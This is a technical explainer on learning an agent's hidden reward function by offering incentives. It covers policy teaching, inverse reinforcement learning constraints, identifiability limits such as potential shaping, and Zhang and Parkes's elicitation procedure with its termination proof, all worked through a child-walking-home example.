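# Learning an Agent's Reward Function by Choosing Incentives and Queries

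## What does it mean to learn an agent's reward by offering it incentives?

Learning an agent's reward function through incentives is a problem in both artificial intelligence and economics. An agent makes decisions according to preferences that no one else can see. A second party, the principal, wants to learn those preferences or change the agent's behaviour, but cannot give it orders. The principal can make small changes to the agent's situation, usually by attaching a payment to some outcomes, and then watch what the agent does. If the agent turns down an offer, it must prefer its usual behaviour by at least the size of the offer, and the principal can use that information to choose a better offer next time.

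Most examples in the literature are everyday situations. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) describes a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating and offers the tenant money to choose a cheaper thermostat setting, without knowing how much the tenant minds the cold. *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) considers a website whose developer wants visitors to view certain pages in a certain order. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes parents whose child likes to go to the park after school, and who can offer him television time or snack money if he comes home. Zhang and Parkes began this line of work, and their papers call the principal the "interested party".

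Here the principal sees the agent's behaviour but does not know what the agent wants. Zhang and Parkes point out that principal-agent theory in economics deals mainly with the opposite difficulty. In that theory, the employer usually knows what the worker wants but cannot see what the worker does.

### The agent's decision problem

Most of this work describes the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) that give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward n periods away is multiplied by γⁿ, so later rewards count for less.

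A policy π is a rule that picks an action π(s) in every state. Its value function V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. The value of a state is therefore its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state.

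For example, in a simplified version of the walk home from school, the agent begins in a start state with no reward and moves to the park, the library or home, where it stays for good. Its reward per period is 3 at the park, 2 at the library and 1 at home, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Once at the park, the agent's discounted rewards are 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which add up to 6. It gets there one period after the start, so from the start the park is worth half of 6, or 3. The same calculation gives 2 for the library and 1 for home, so the agent goes to the park. These values equal the rewards per period because γ = 0.5.

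### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation by starting from the agent's behaviour and looking for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. IRL is appealing partly because people often cannot write down their own objectives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where someone would have to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

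The basic result, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The condition is that, in every state, the future that the policy's action leads to must be worth at least as much as the future that any other action leads to, if the agent returns to the policy afterwards.

To turn this into a formula, stack the rewards of all the states into a vector R. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a for the matrix when it takes action a everywhere. The value equation becomes V = R + γP_πV, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expected value of the next state is P_πV if the agent keeps to its policy and P_aV if it departs from it once with action a. The policy is optimal when the first is at least as large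 as the second in every state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

These are the IRL constraints. Everything in the formula except R comes from the environment and the observed policy, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, which a computer can handle easily. Amin and Singh (2016) stress in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function fits the observed policy if and only if it satisfies these constraints. With upper and lower limits on each reward, the reward functions that fit form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces in a space that has one dimension per state.

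In the example, the constraints leave many reward functions possible. When the principal sees the agent go to the park, it learns only that the park is worth at least as much to the agent as the library or home. The true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit this observation, but so do 3, 1 and 2, or 100, 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to avoid the park. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of IRL. They proposed heuristics for picking one plausible candidate, such as the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

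An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a human expert can give it any sensible reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour. A principal who wants to pay an agent to act differently cannot choose the agent's reward function, so the payments have to be large enough to outweigh the agent's existing preferences. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the example of a car buyer whose purchase will not change for a five-dollar discount. A seller who has learned only the relative strength of the buyer's preferences, and not their size in dollars, might offer the discount anyway.

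### Incentives and their limits

An incentive function Δ adds a reward Δ(s) to each state, and the agent plans as if its reward function were R + Δ, where R is its own reward function. The principal chooses Δ and so knows it exactly. Because Δ is also in the same units as R, the agent's response gives the principal some information about how large its own rewards are.

Suppose the principal wants the agent to go home and offers Δ per period for being there. Home is now worth 1 + Δ at the start, compared with 3 for the park and 2 for the library, so the agent goes home only if Δ exceeds 2. If Δ is exactly 2, the agent is indifferent between home and the park and might choose either, so the methods usually require a small margin in favour of the target behaviour.

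The principal in these models has a budget. Zhang and Parkes call an incentive function admissible if it meets two conditions:

- The expected discounted sum of payments, counted from the start state for an agent that follows the target policy, stays within a limit D_max.
- Δ(s) is never negative, so there are no punishments.

The cost of a payment is calculated the same way as the value of a reward. A payment of Δ per period at home adds up to 2Δ measured from arrival, and half of that, Δ, measured from the start. Sending the agent home therefore takes a budget of more than 2. If D_max is 1.5, no admissible incentive can send it there. The budget covers only what the agent would collect under the target policy, so an offer attached to a state that policy never visits does not count against the budget.

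Without the ban on punishments, the budget would hardly constrain the principal. The principal could charge the agent a fine of 2.5 per period at the park and 1.5 at the library. Both would then be worth 0.5 to the agent, so it would go home for its reward of 1, and nobody would ever pay anything.

If the principal knew R, it could use Zhang and Parkes's linear program to find the cheapest admissible Δ for a chosen target policy, or to show that there is none. But a principal who has only seen the agent walk to the park cannot tell rewards of 3, 2 and 1 from rewards of 30, 20 and 10. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but an incentive of a little over 2 will bring it home in the first, while the second takes more than 20.

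Simpler models leave out the sequence of states. In Reddi and Brunskill's model, the agent has a default action and accepts an offer δ to take another action whenever that action's reward plus δ exceeds the default's reward. The least acceptable offer is the gap between the two rewards, which in the running example is 2 for home and 1 for the library. In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), the principal sets an incentive for every action at once, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The paper assumes that the possible incentives span the range of the agent's own expected rewards, since smaller incentives might never change the order of the actions. The running example also reduces to a single choice of this kind, because every move in it is permanent. Longer problems do not, because a payment in one state also changes the appeal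 of every state that leads to it.

### Finding out, and getting one's way

A principal may have either of two goals, and they come apart more often than one would expect.

One aim is identification, which means working out R itself. This is Amin and Singh's aim, and they mention an experimental psychologist who wants to understand what motivates a mouse and a marketer who wants to know what a website's users would value. Such an observer may also want to use the learned reward function to predict behaviour in a new setting, so it matters whether the function is right.

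The other goal is to induce a target policy, the behaviour that the principal wants to see. This is the problem in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009), and the principal can solve it while much of the reward function is still unknown. If the principal offers 2.5 per period at home and the agent goes home, the principal has what it wanted. It now knows that the agent prefers the park to home by no more than 2.5, but not that the true gap is 2. It still knows only that the agent likes the library no better than the park. The library could be worth 2, or the agent could detest it, but the principal has no reason to spend another round finding out. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the principal therefore guesses a reward function, offers the incentive that would work if the guess were true, and stops as soon as the agent does as hoped, whether or not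 the guess was correct.

Knowing the reward also doesn't guarantee that the principal can control the agent. With a budget of 1.5, a principal who knows R perfectly still cannot get the agent home.

Inducement has looser variants. The parents in Zhang and Parkes have a reward function of their own rather than a single route in mind. They look for the behaviour that scores best on it among those their limited incentives can induce, so a child who visits the park and then comes home may be the best they can get. The landlord in Reddi and Brunskill wants to minimise total cost over many interactions, including the cost of incentives, and every offer made just to learn something adds to that total.

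### Why not simply ask?

Researchers on preference elicitation had already developed ways to question people so that each answer puts a bound on the person's utility function. Zhang and Parkes accept that such questions have worked in combinatorial auctions (where people bid on bundles of goods) and in tuning user interfaces, but argue that sequential problems are different. The worth of a state depends on where it leads, so an agent will find it hard to report a reward for that state alone. Asking about whole policies is no better, because there are far too many of them and the agent has considered only a few. They also object that questioning is intrusive. In their value-based paper, they add that a principal that cannot make the agent act in a certain way is unlikely to be able to make it answer questions.

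Reddi and Brunskill give further reasons why asking an agent about its preferences may not work. A person may be unaware of their own preferences about exercise or healthy food, or in denial about them. A baby cannot answer. An agent that expects its answers to affect its pay has a motive to distort them.

The point about difficulty seems the strongest of these. The point about dishonesty applies to incentives too, since an agent that would lie in an interview could also turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one. Each round of watching also requires a stretch of real behaviour and perhaps real money. The 2008 papers make a plausible case for the indirect route, but neither tests incentives against questions.

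By 2008, economists had long inferred preferences from choices under the name of revealed preference, and IRL does the same. But those techniques passively observed behaviour in one fixed environment. Zhang and Parkes added a principal that changes the environment to produce new evidence.

### What the methods take for granted

The principal knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and lacks only the reward function R. To read the agent's response as a set of inequalities, the principal also relies mainly on four assumptions about the agent.

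The agent plans optimally, meaning that it finds and follows the best policy for R + Δ. It need not understand its own preferences, as long as its behaviour eventually matches that of an optimal planner.

The agent's reward function R must stay the same throughout, because inequalities from different rounds can be combined only if they describe the same R. If the child tires of the park halfway through, the early and late responses may contradict each other, in which case no reward function will fit them all.

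The agent is assumed to be myopic about incentives. It may plan far ahead within its own decision problem, but it does not consider how its response will affect later offers. Without this assumption, a child who would come home for 2.5 might go to the park if he thought the offer would rise to 4. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes themselves call the assumption restrictive once the principal is learning from the agent's responses.

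The principal sees the agent's whole policy, which is what the agent would do in every state, including states it never reaches. The running example has only one choice to see, but on a map of streets the principal would need to know which way the child would turn at every corner. Amin and Singh consider this assumption too strong for many settings and also treat the case in which the principal sees only trajectories, which are the states the agent visits and the actions it takes.

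Zhang and Parkes concede that the assumptions of planning, persistence and myopia are hard to satisfy. They say mild violations pose no major problem, but do not test this. Later work has relaxed the assumptions, usually a few at a time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier studies that allowed for human error still assumed the human's policy was fixed over time. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the agent reports private information to the principal in every round, and the report may be false.

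## What can an agent's responses reveal, and what stays hidden?

The principal cannot recover the agent's reward function R exactly, however many rounds it runs, even if the agent plans perfectly, R never changes and the principal sees the agent's whole policy. Some of the missing information never matters, but the rest can matter a good deal, depending on whether the principal wants to give the agent incentives or predict what it will do in another setting.

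### Payments reveal the size of a reward

The IRL constraints require a quantity to be non-negative, and multiplying R by a positive number keeps it non-negative. Watching the agent alone therefore cannot distinguish rewards of 3, 2 and 1 from rewards of 30, 20 and 10, although bringing the agent home takes ten times the incentive in the second case. It also cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

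Observing the agent in more environments cannot reveal the scale of its rewards or a constant added to all of them. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A reward of zero in every state also remains consistent with the agent's behavior in any series of environments. They call the ambiguity about scale and constant "representational" unidentifiability and consider it superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 describe the same motives in different units, much like amounts counted in dollars or cents. This seems right for a psychologist studying a mouse, but a principal that has to pay in dollars needs to know how many dollars a unit of reward is worth.

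Incentives supply the missing unit. If the agent responds to an incentive function Δ with policy π′, then R + Δ must satisfy the constraints for π′, as in the method of Zhang and Parkes:

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ 0 for every action a.

The principal knows Δ, so it can move the Δ terms to the right-hand side of the inequality. The expression in R must then be at least some known number. That number is usually not zero, so doubling or halving R can break the inequality.

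In the running example, suppose the principal offers 1.5 per period at home and the agent still goes to the park. The park must then be worth at least 1.5 more to the agent than home. This rules out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences would have taken the money. If the agent then accepts an offer of 2.5, the gap is at most 2.5, which rules out rewards of 30, 20 and 10. Each refusal gives a lower bound on the gap, and each acceptance gives an upper bound. Each response also shrinks the consistent set, which is the set of reward functions compatible with every response so far. With a large enough budget, the principal can estimate the true gap of 2 as precisely as it likes, and it can use offers at the library to do the same for the gap of 1 between the park and the library.

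### What no incentive can detect

Knowing the gaps between an agent's rewards is not enough to determine the rewards themselves. An agent with rewards of 13, 12 and 11 would respond to every offer exactly as the agent with 3, 2 and 1 does. Adding 10 to every reward is the simplest case of potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied potential shaping to find which extra rewards a designer could give a learning machine as guidance without changing which behaviour was best.

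Let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and write it R(s, a, s′). Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and call it the state's potential. The shaped reward function is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each move, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

To see why this changes no decision, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

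[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. Discounting shrinks terms far in the future towards zero, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the principal adds an incentive function Δ to both R and R′, a given policy collects the same payments in both cases, and the shaping terms cancel as before. An agent with R therefore has the same optimal policies as an agent with R′ under every incentive the principal could offer.

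Shaping is also the only thing that stays hidden if the principal can attach any payment to any move. Suppose two reward functions R and R′ lead to the same optimal policies under every incentive. The incentive Δ = −R, plus a constant to keep the payments from being negative, makes an agent with R indifferent between all policies. An agent with R′ must then be indifferent as well, so the difference R′ − R has the same expected discounted total, V(s), under every policy that starts from s. The expected difference on a single move must therefore be V(s) minus γ times the expected V(s′), whichever action the agent takes, and that is a shaping term with Φ = −V. A principal with a small budget, or one that can pay in only some states, will be left with more uncertainty than this.

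Ng, Harada and Russell found that positive rescaling and potential-based shaping are the only changes to a reward function that are certain to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is known about the MDP. An observer can detect rescaling by offering incentives in known units, because the payments stay fixed when the rewards are rescaled, but cannot detect shaping this way.

### Same responses, different tastes

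Shaping can produce an agent that seems to want something quite different from the original. In the running example, if Φ is 6 at home and 0 elsewhere, the shaped agent gets a reward of 3 for setting off home, since γ · 6 = 3. Once there, it gets 1 + 3 − 6 = −2 per period instead of 1, so it enjoys heading home but dislikes being there. Discounted to the start, the rewards at home add up to −2. Adding the 3 for setting off gives 1, which is what home was worth to the original agent.

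A principal that wants to bring the agent home loses nothing by mistaking one of the two agents for the other, because both will accept a payment of just over 2 per period and refuse anything less.

If the streets change so that every visit lasts one period and the agent then returns to the start, the original agent still prefers the park. A round trip there is worth 1.5 at the start, and because each trip takes two periods, repeating it forever is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2. Repeated trips home are worth only 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. A principal that had settled on the shaped rewards would calculate that a trip home brings 3 for setting off and −2 one period later, for a discounted value of 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 per trip and about 2.67 in all. It would wrongly expect the agent to walk home without any payment.

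The shaping formula itself works here. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) restates the 1999 result as holding in every MDP. For a move from home back to the start, the formula gives a reward of 1 + 0 − 6 = −5, and with −5 in place of −2 the trips home are again worth about 0.67. But the agent never made that move in the old streets. The −2 that the principal learned for being at home already included the potential of the next state, which used to be home again, so it is no longer correct once the next state changes.

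Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, because γ appears in the formula. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the point to agents whose weight on later rewards does not fall by the same factor each period. It constructs pairs of reward functions that lead such an agent to act identically but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. A reward function learned from such an agent could therefore produce the wrong behaviour in a standard planner.

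So whether shaping matters depends on what the principal plans to change. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) argue that forecasting the effect of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial trades, requires knowing investors' preferences as well as their past trading. But a tax is a negative incentive. If it doesn't change how the market moves, shaping doesn't affect the forecast, and the forecaster mainly needs the scale of the investors' reward function. The full reward function becomes important when a reform also changes how the market moves.

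### Rewards that depend only on the state

In the models of Zhang and Parkes and of Amin and Singh, the reward depends only on the state. A shaped reward must too, which leaves much less room for shaping. An agent at the start cannot get 3 for setting off home and nothing for setting off to the park, so these models rule out the agent with the strange taste for heading home.

In the running example, all three destinations must have the same potential, or else the reward at the start would depend on where the agent went next. The principal can therefore choose only two potentials freely, whereas with rewards on moves it could choose four, one per state. One shifts the rewards of the park, library and home together, and the other changes the reward of the start state, which the agent collects exactly once whatever it does.

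*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that this kind of restriction reduces shaping in most environments without eliminating it. It is generally still possible to give every state the same potential, which adds a constant to every reward. How much other shaping is possible depends on the layout of the environment.

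Cao and colleagues give a test for environments in which each action has only one possible outcome. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single move from the same state. If chains of links connect all the states, only the constant remains undetermined. In the example, the park, library and home are linked through the start, but no move leads into the start, so it has no links and its reward stays undetermined relative to theirs. If the agent could walk back from home to the start, it could choose at home between staying and returning, which would link those two states and leave only the constant undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove this for an agent that acts with some randomness, but the same equations determine how much shaping stays hidden from a principal that offers incentives to a perfect planner.

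### Watching the agent in a second environment

The other way to remove shaping is to watch the same preferences at work under different conditions. Most results of this kind assume an agent with an entropy-regularised objective. It maximises its reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices varied. Such an agent takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often:

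π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state, both including the bonus.

A noisy agent reveals more than a perfect planner does. A planner's choice of the park shows only that the park is at least as good as the alternatives. If a noisy agent goes there 60% of the time, a principal who knows λ can work out how much better the park is. The known λ sets the unit of reward, as a payment does for a perfect planner. If λ were unknown, the principal couldn't determine the scale of R, because doubling both R and λ gives the same probabilities.

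Cao and colleagues show exactly what one policy leaves open. For any function v on the states, there is one reward function that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′).

The terms in v are a shaping term with Φ = −v. Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 numbers free, one per state.

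A second environment supplies another formula of this kind for the same rewards. Setting the two equal gives a system of linear equations in the two unknown value functions, v and ṽ. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s, a, s′) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. In words, apart from constants, no shaping term in one environment can pass for a shaping term in the other. If the pair meets this condition and some reward function fits both policies, that reward function is unique up to an added constant. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both.

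Rolland and colleagues turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix formed by placing I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side for each action a, then stacking the resulting rows for all actions. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has one column for each of the 2|S| unknown values, but its rank is always below 2|S| because the constant cannot be determined.

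If only the discount factor changes, the condition is simpler. The matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must have rank |S| − 1. In the running example, the agent's actions lead to different places only at the start. The three destinations there give two independent differences, but four states require three, so watching a patient and an impatient version of the agent would not be enough to determine its rewards. A path from home back to the start would supply the third difference. Rolland and colleagues note that the same rank condition determines whether a single policy is enough to identify a reward that does not depend on the action.

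Rolland and colleagues generated 100 of these problems at random, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and all had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the rewards on a grid of 100 squares, up to a constant, from two agents whose moves went astray at different rates. Two agents with different discount factors worked as well. In these tests, the researchers knew the environments exactly. When transition probabilities are estimated, small errors can change the rank, so the researchers require a margin. The second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from a further drop in rank, must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix and |A| is the number of actions.

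In more realistic environments, the reward function often can't be identified because some variables, such as the weather or the price of oil, change regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a child gets an extra 5 units of happiness on every sunny day, wherever he is. Nothing he does affects the weather, so none of his choices will reflect those 5 units. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases observing any number of agents is not enough to identify the reward function, even if the weather follows a different pattern for each agent. Payments would not reveal the 5 units either, because a reward that depends only on the weather is a shaping term.

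A reward function that cannot be identified may still predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward function that fits two observed agents gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an agent there would add no information about the rewards. They tested this on a windy grid of 400 states. After they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, observing more agents added no information, and the rewards learned from those four produced an optimal policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the stacked matrix had a rank of 552, but identification required 799. The learned reward function still predicted the firm's behaviour when the shocks to its productivity were far more variable than in the two observed environments. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted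 sum of three known accounting quantities, they could recover it exactly, including the constant.

A deadline can also take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed number of periods left, a reward function that stays the same over time and a known final payoff. As the end approaches, the agent has fewer future consequences to consider, so its policy changes, which helps to separate immediate rewards from future ones. The rewards can be determined up to a constant from d + 1 periods if each move has only one possible outcome and the agent can both stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves. However, the principal needs to know the agent's choice probabilities in each period and can't learn them from a single run.

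### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues put these results into a common framework. They treat each data source as a function that takes a reward function as input, so a source cannot distinguish two reward functions that produce the same output. They then ask which changes to the reward function leave the output unchanged. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent produces it, so it does not cover the separate problem of modeling the agent's errors incorrectly.

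When rewards can depend on the next state, there is another kind of ambiguity, called redistribution. Suppose a bus takes the agent to the park or the library with equal probability, and the ride is worth 2 on average. The ride could be worth 2 in both cases, or 4 if it ends at the park and 0 if it ends at the library. The agent will make the same choices either way, because only the average affects them.

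| What the principal sees | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, with every optimal action shown | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including shaping, redistribution and rescaling |
| The policy of a noisy agent with a known noise level | Shaping and redistribution |
| The paths that this noisy agent takes | Shaping, redistribution and the rewards of moves it can never reach |
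| Choices between lotteries over full paths | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, rescaling and the rewards of unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of full paths | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states and the rewards of unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of paths | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of paths | At least rescaling and the rewards of impossible moves, and more in some environments |

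This classification omits incentives, but the argument with Δ = −R shows where they fit. With unrestricted payments, a principal can learn everything about a perfect planner's reward function except shaping and redistribution. It could learn the same from a noisy agent's complete policy without payments, if it knew the noise level.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the agent makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference. Suppose an agent compares a single move with doing nothing and prefers the move with probability p. In the standard model, the reward of the move is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)), where β is a known number that is larger when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this calculation depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. It also requires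 the agent to judge a single move apart from its consequences, which Zhang and Parkes thought people would find hard. But answers of this kind would expose shaping, which no incentive in a fixed environment can do.

The most pessimistic result in the paper depends on redistribution. Rewards of 1,000 for a bus ride that ends at the park and −996 for one that ends at the library also average 2 when the two destinations are equally likely. If the route changes so that the bus reaches the park 60% of the time, those rewards make the ride worth about 202, whereas a reward of 2 for either destination still makes it worth 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, a reward function can fit all the old behaviour and still imply any value for the immediate reward. The result disappears if rewards depend only on the state or on the state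 and action, because redistribution is then impossible. Most work on incentives assumes rewards of this kind, though the agent's real preferences may not fit that assumption.

Combining data sources helps only when each one leaves an ambiguity that another resolves. Skalse and colleagues observe that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

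## Which methods are guaranteed to find the right incentives in few rounds?

A principal that only wants to steer the agent needs an incentive that works. Zhang and Parkes proved in 2008 that the principal can find one, or learn that none exists, in a limited number of rounds. If the principal wants the agent to follow one particular policy, it may need a few hundred rounds at worst for a small problem, but if it wants the best behaviour its budget can buy, the proven limit is more rounds than anyone could run.

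### When the principal knows the rewards

Suppose the principal knows R and has chosen a target policy π_T. Write P_T for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π_T. The discounted payments that the agent would then collect are V_Δ = (I − γP_T)⁻¹Δ, by the same formula as for rewards. Zhang and Parkes find the cheapest admissible incentive with a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The program minimises V_Δ(start) under these conditions:

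- γ(P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε, in every state and for every action a other than the target's
- V_Δ(start) ≤ D_max
- Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state

The condition containing ε is the set of IRL constraints for the target policy, with R + Δ in place of R and a small positive number in place of zero. Its left-hand side is what the agent would lose by taking action a once and then returning to the target policy. If every such loss is at least ε, the target is the agent's only optimal policy. (The published program leaves out the factor γ, which changes only the units of ε. With the factor, ε is a difference in discounted value, as it is in Zhang and Parkes's value-based paper.)

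In the walk home from school, any payment above 2 per period brings the agent home. With ε = 0.01, the cheapest incentive is 2.01 per period at home and nothing anywhere else. If the budget is 2.005, the program has no solution, even though paying that amount would bring the agent home. So when the program has no solution, the principal knows only that no admissible incentive works by a margin of ε or more.

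Payments on states cannot strictly induce every policy, even with an unlimited budget. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states in which the agent can either stay or move to the other one. If the target policy is to stay in both, the agent must strictly prefer each state to the other, which is impossible. A principal that can pay for actions as well as states can avoid this problem by paying the agent to stay.

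A computer can easily find incentives that induce a given target behaviour, but choosing the target that scores best on the principal's own reward function is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Zhang and Parkes prove this with an agent that walks past a row of items and can pick up or leave each one. Carrying an item takes effort equal to its weight and brings the principal some value. The agent picks up an item only if the principal pays for that effort. Deciding which items to pay for on a limited budget is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. For small cases, Zhang and Parkes use a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be 0 or 1. Here those unknowns represent which action the agent takes in each state.

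### Guessing the rewards and testing the guess

When the principal doesn't know R, it can guess. Zhang and Parkes call their procedure active indirect elicitation. It begins with the reward functions that fit the agent's original policy and whose values all lie between −Rmax and Rmax, where Rmax is a limit that the principal assumes in advance. The principal then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a reward function R̂ from the consistent set, along with an admissible incentive Δ̂ that would induce the target with margin ε if R̂ were the agent's reward function. If no such pair exists, stop and report that the target is out of reach.
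2. Offer Δ̂ and observe the agent's new policy π′.
3. If π′ is the target policy, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the IRL constraints that R + Δ̂ must satisfy for π′ to be optimal, and return to step 1.

The constraints in step 4 rule out R̂, because an agent with that reward function would have followed the target. They usually rule out many other reward functions too. A policy for 16 states and 5 actions gives 64 inequalities, one for each action that the agent did not choose in each state. Zhang and Parkes point out that the answer to a direct question typically gives only one inequality.

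In the running example, suppose the principal can spend up to 4 and first guesses that the park is worth 1 to the agent and the other places nothing. It offers 1.01 per period at home. The agent still goes to the park, so it prefers the park to home by at least 1.01. The principal next guesses that the park is worth 2.5 and the other places nothing, and offers 2.51. The agent goes home, so the search ends after two rounds. Both guesses were wrong, and the principal is paying about 0.5 more than it has to. This is allowed because Zhang and Parkes don't require the cheapest incentive when R is unknown.

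A principal that doesn't mind overpaying could skip the guessing here and offer its whole budget for being at home. If the agent turned that down, no smaller offer would have worked either. Guessing matters when paying more can make the plan fail. Suppose parents want their child to spend one period at the library and then go home. If they pay too much for the library, he may stay there, and if they pay too much for being at home, he may skip the library. The right balance depends on his rewards, so the parents have to learn something about those rewards.

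### Why the search must end

Zhang and Parkes prove that this procedure ends after a finite number of rounds, no matter how the principal picks its guesses. It ends because each failed offer rules out every reward function in a cube around the guess. Their value-based paper sketches the argument and omits only short steps.

Suppose the principal guesses R̂ and offers Δ̂, and the agent does not follow the target policy. Now take any reward function R′ that differs from R̂ by less than δ in every state. Over time, the difference in what an agent collects under the target policy comes to less than

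δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

Switching from R̂ to R′ therefore changes the value of each state by less than δ/(1 − γ). The agent's loss from departing once from the target is γ times the difference between two expected values of the next state. Each of those can change by less than δ/(1 − γ), so the loss changes by less than 2γδ/(1 − γ). Under R̂ the loss was at least ε, so under R′ it is still positive if

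δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

An agent with reward function R′ would then have followed the target policy too. The actual agent did not, so it cannot have R′. The offer has therefore ruled out every reward function in a cube with side length 2δ centred on R̂.

Dividing the range of possible rewards for each state into intervals of length δ cuts the space of reward functions into at most ⌈2Rmax/δ⌉^|S| cells, where |S| is the number of states and the brackets mean rounding up. Two guesses in the same cell would differ by less than δ in every state, so the failure of the earlier one would have ruled out the later one. Each cell can therefore contain at most one failed guess, and the search ends after at most as many failed guesses as there are cells.

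This proves that the search ends but guarantees little about how soon. In the running example, which has four states and γ = 0.5, a margin of 0.01 gives δ = 0.005. With Rmax = 4, each state has 1,600 intervals, which makes more than six trillion cells in total.

The proof also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that its reward function is fixed. If the agent makes even one planning mistake, the new constraints may exclude its true reward function, and the principal could wrongly report that no incentive works. The same can happen if the principal sets Rmax too low.

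### Guessing from the middle

A principal that chooses its guesses well can rule out much more than a small cube each round. Suppose the parents don't know how much a child prefers the park to home, except that the gap is between 0 and 4. They guess the midpoint and offer slightly more than 2. The child in the running example, whose gap is 2, accepts. A child with a gap of 3.9 refuses, then also refuses offers of slightly more than 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Each round halves the interval, so after log₂(4/0.25) = 4 rounds the parents know the gap to within about 0.25.

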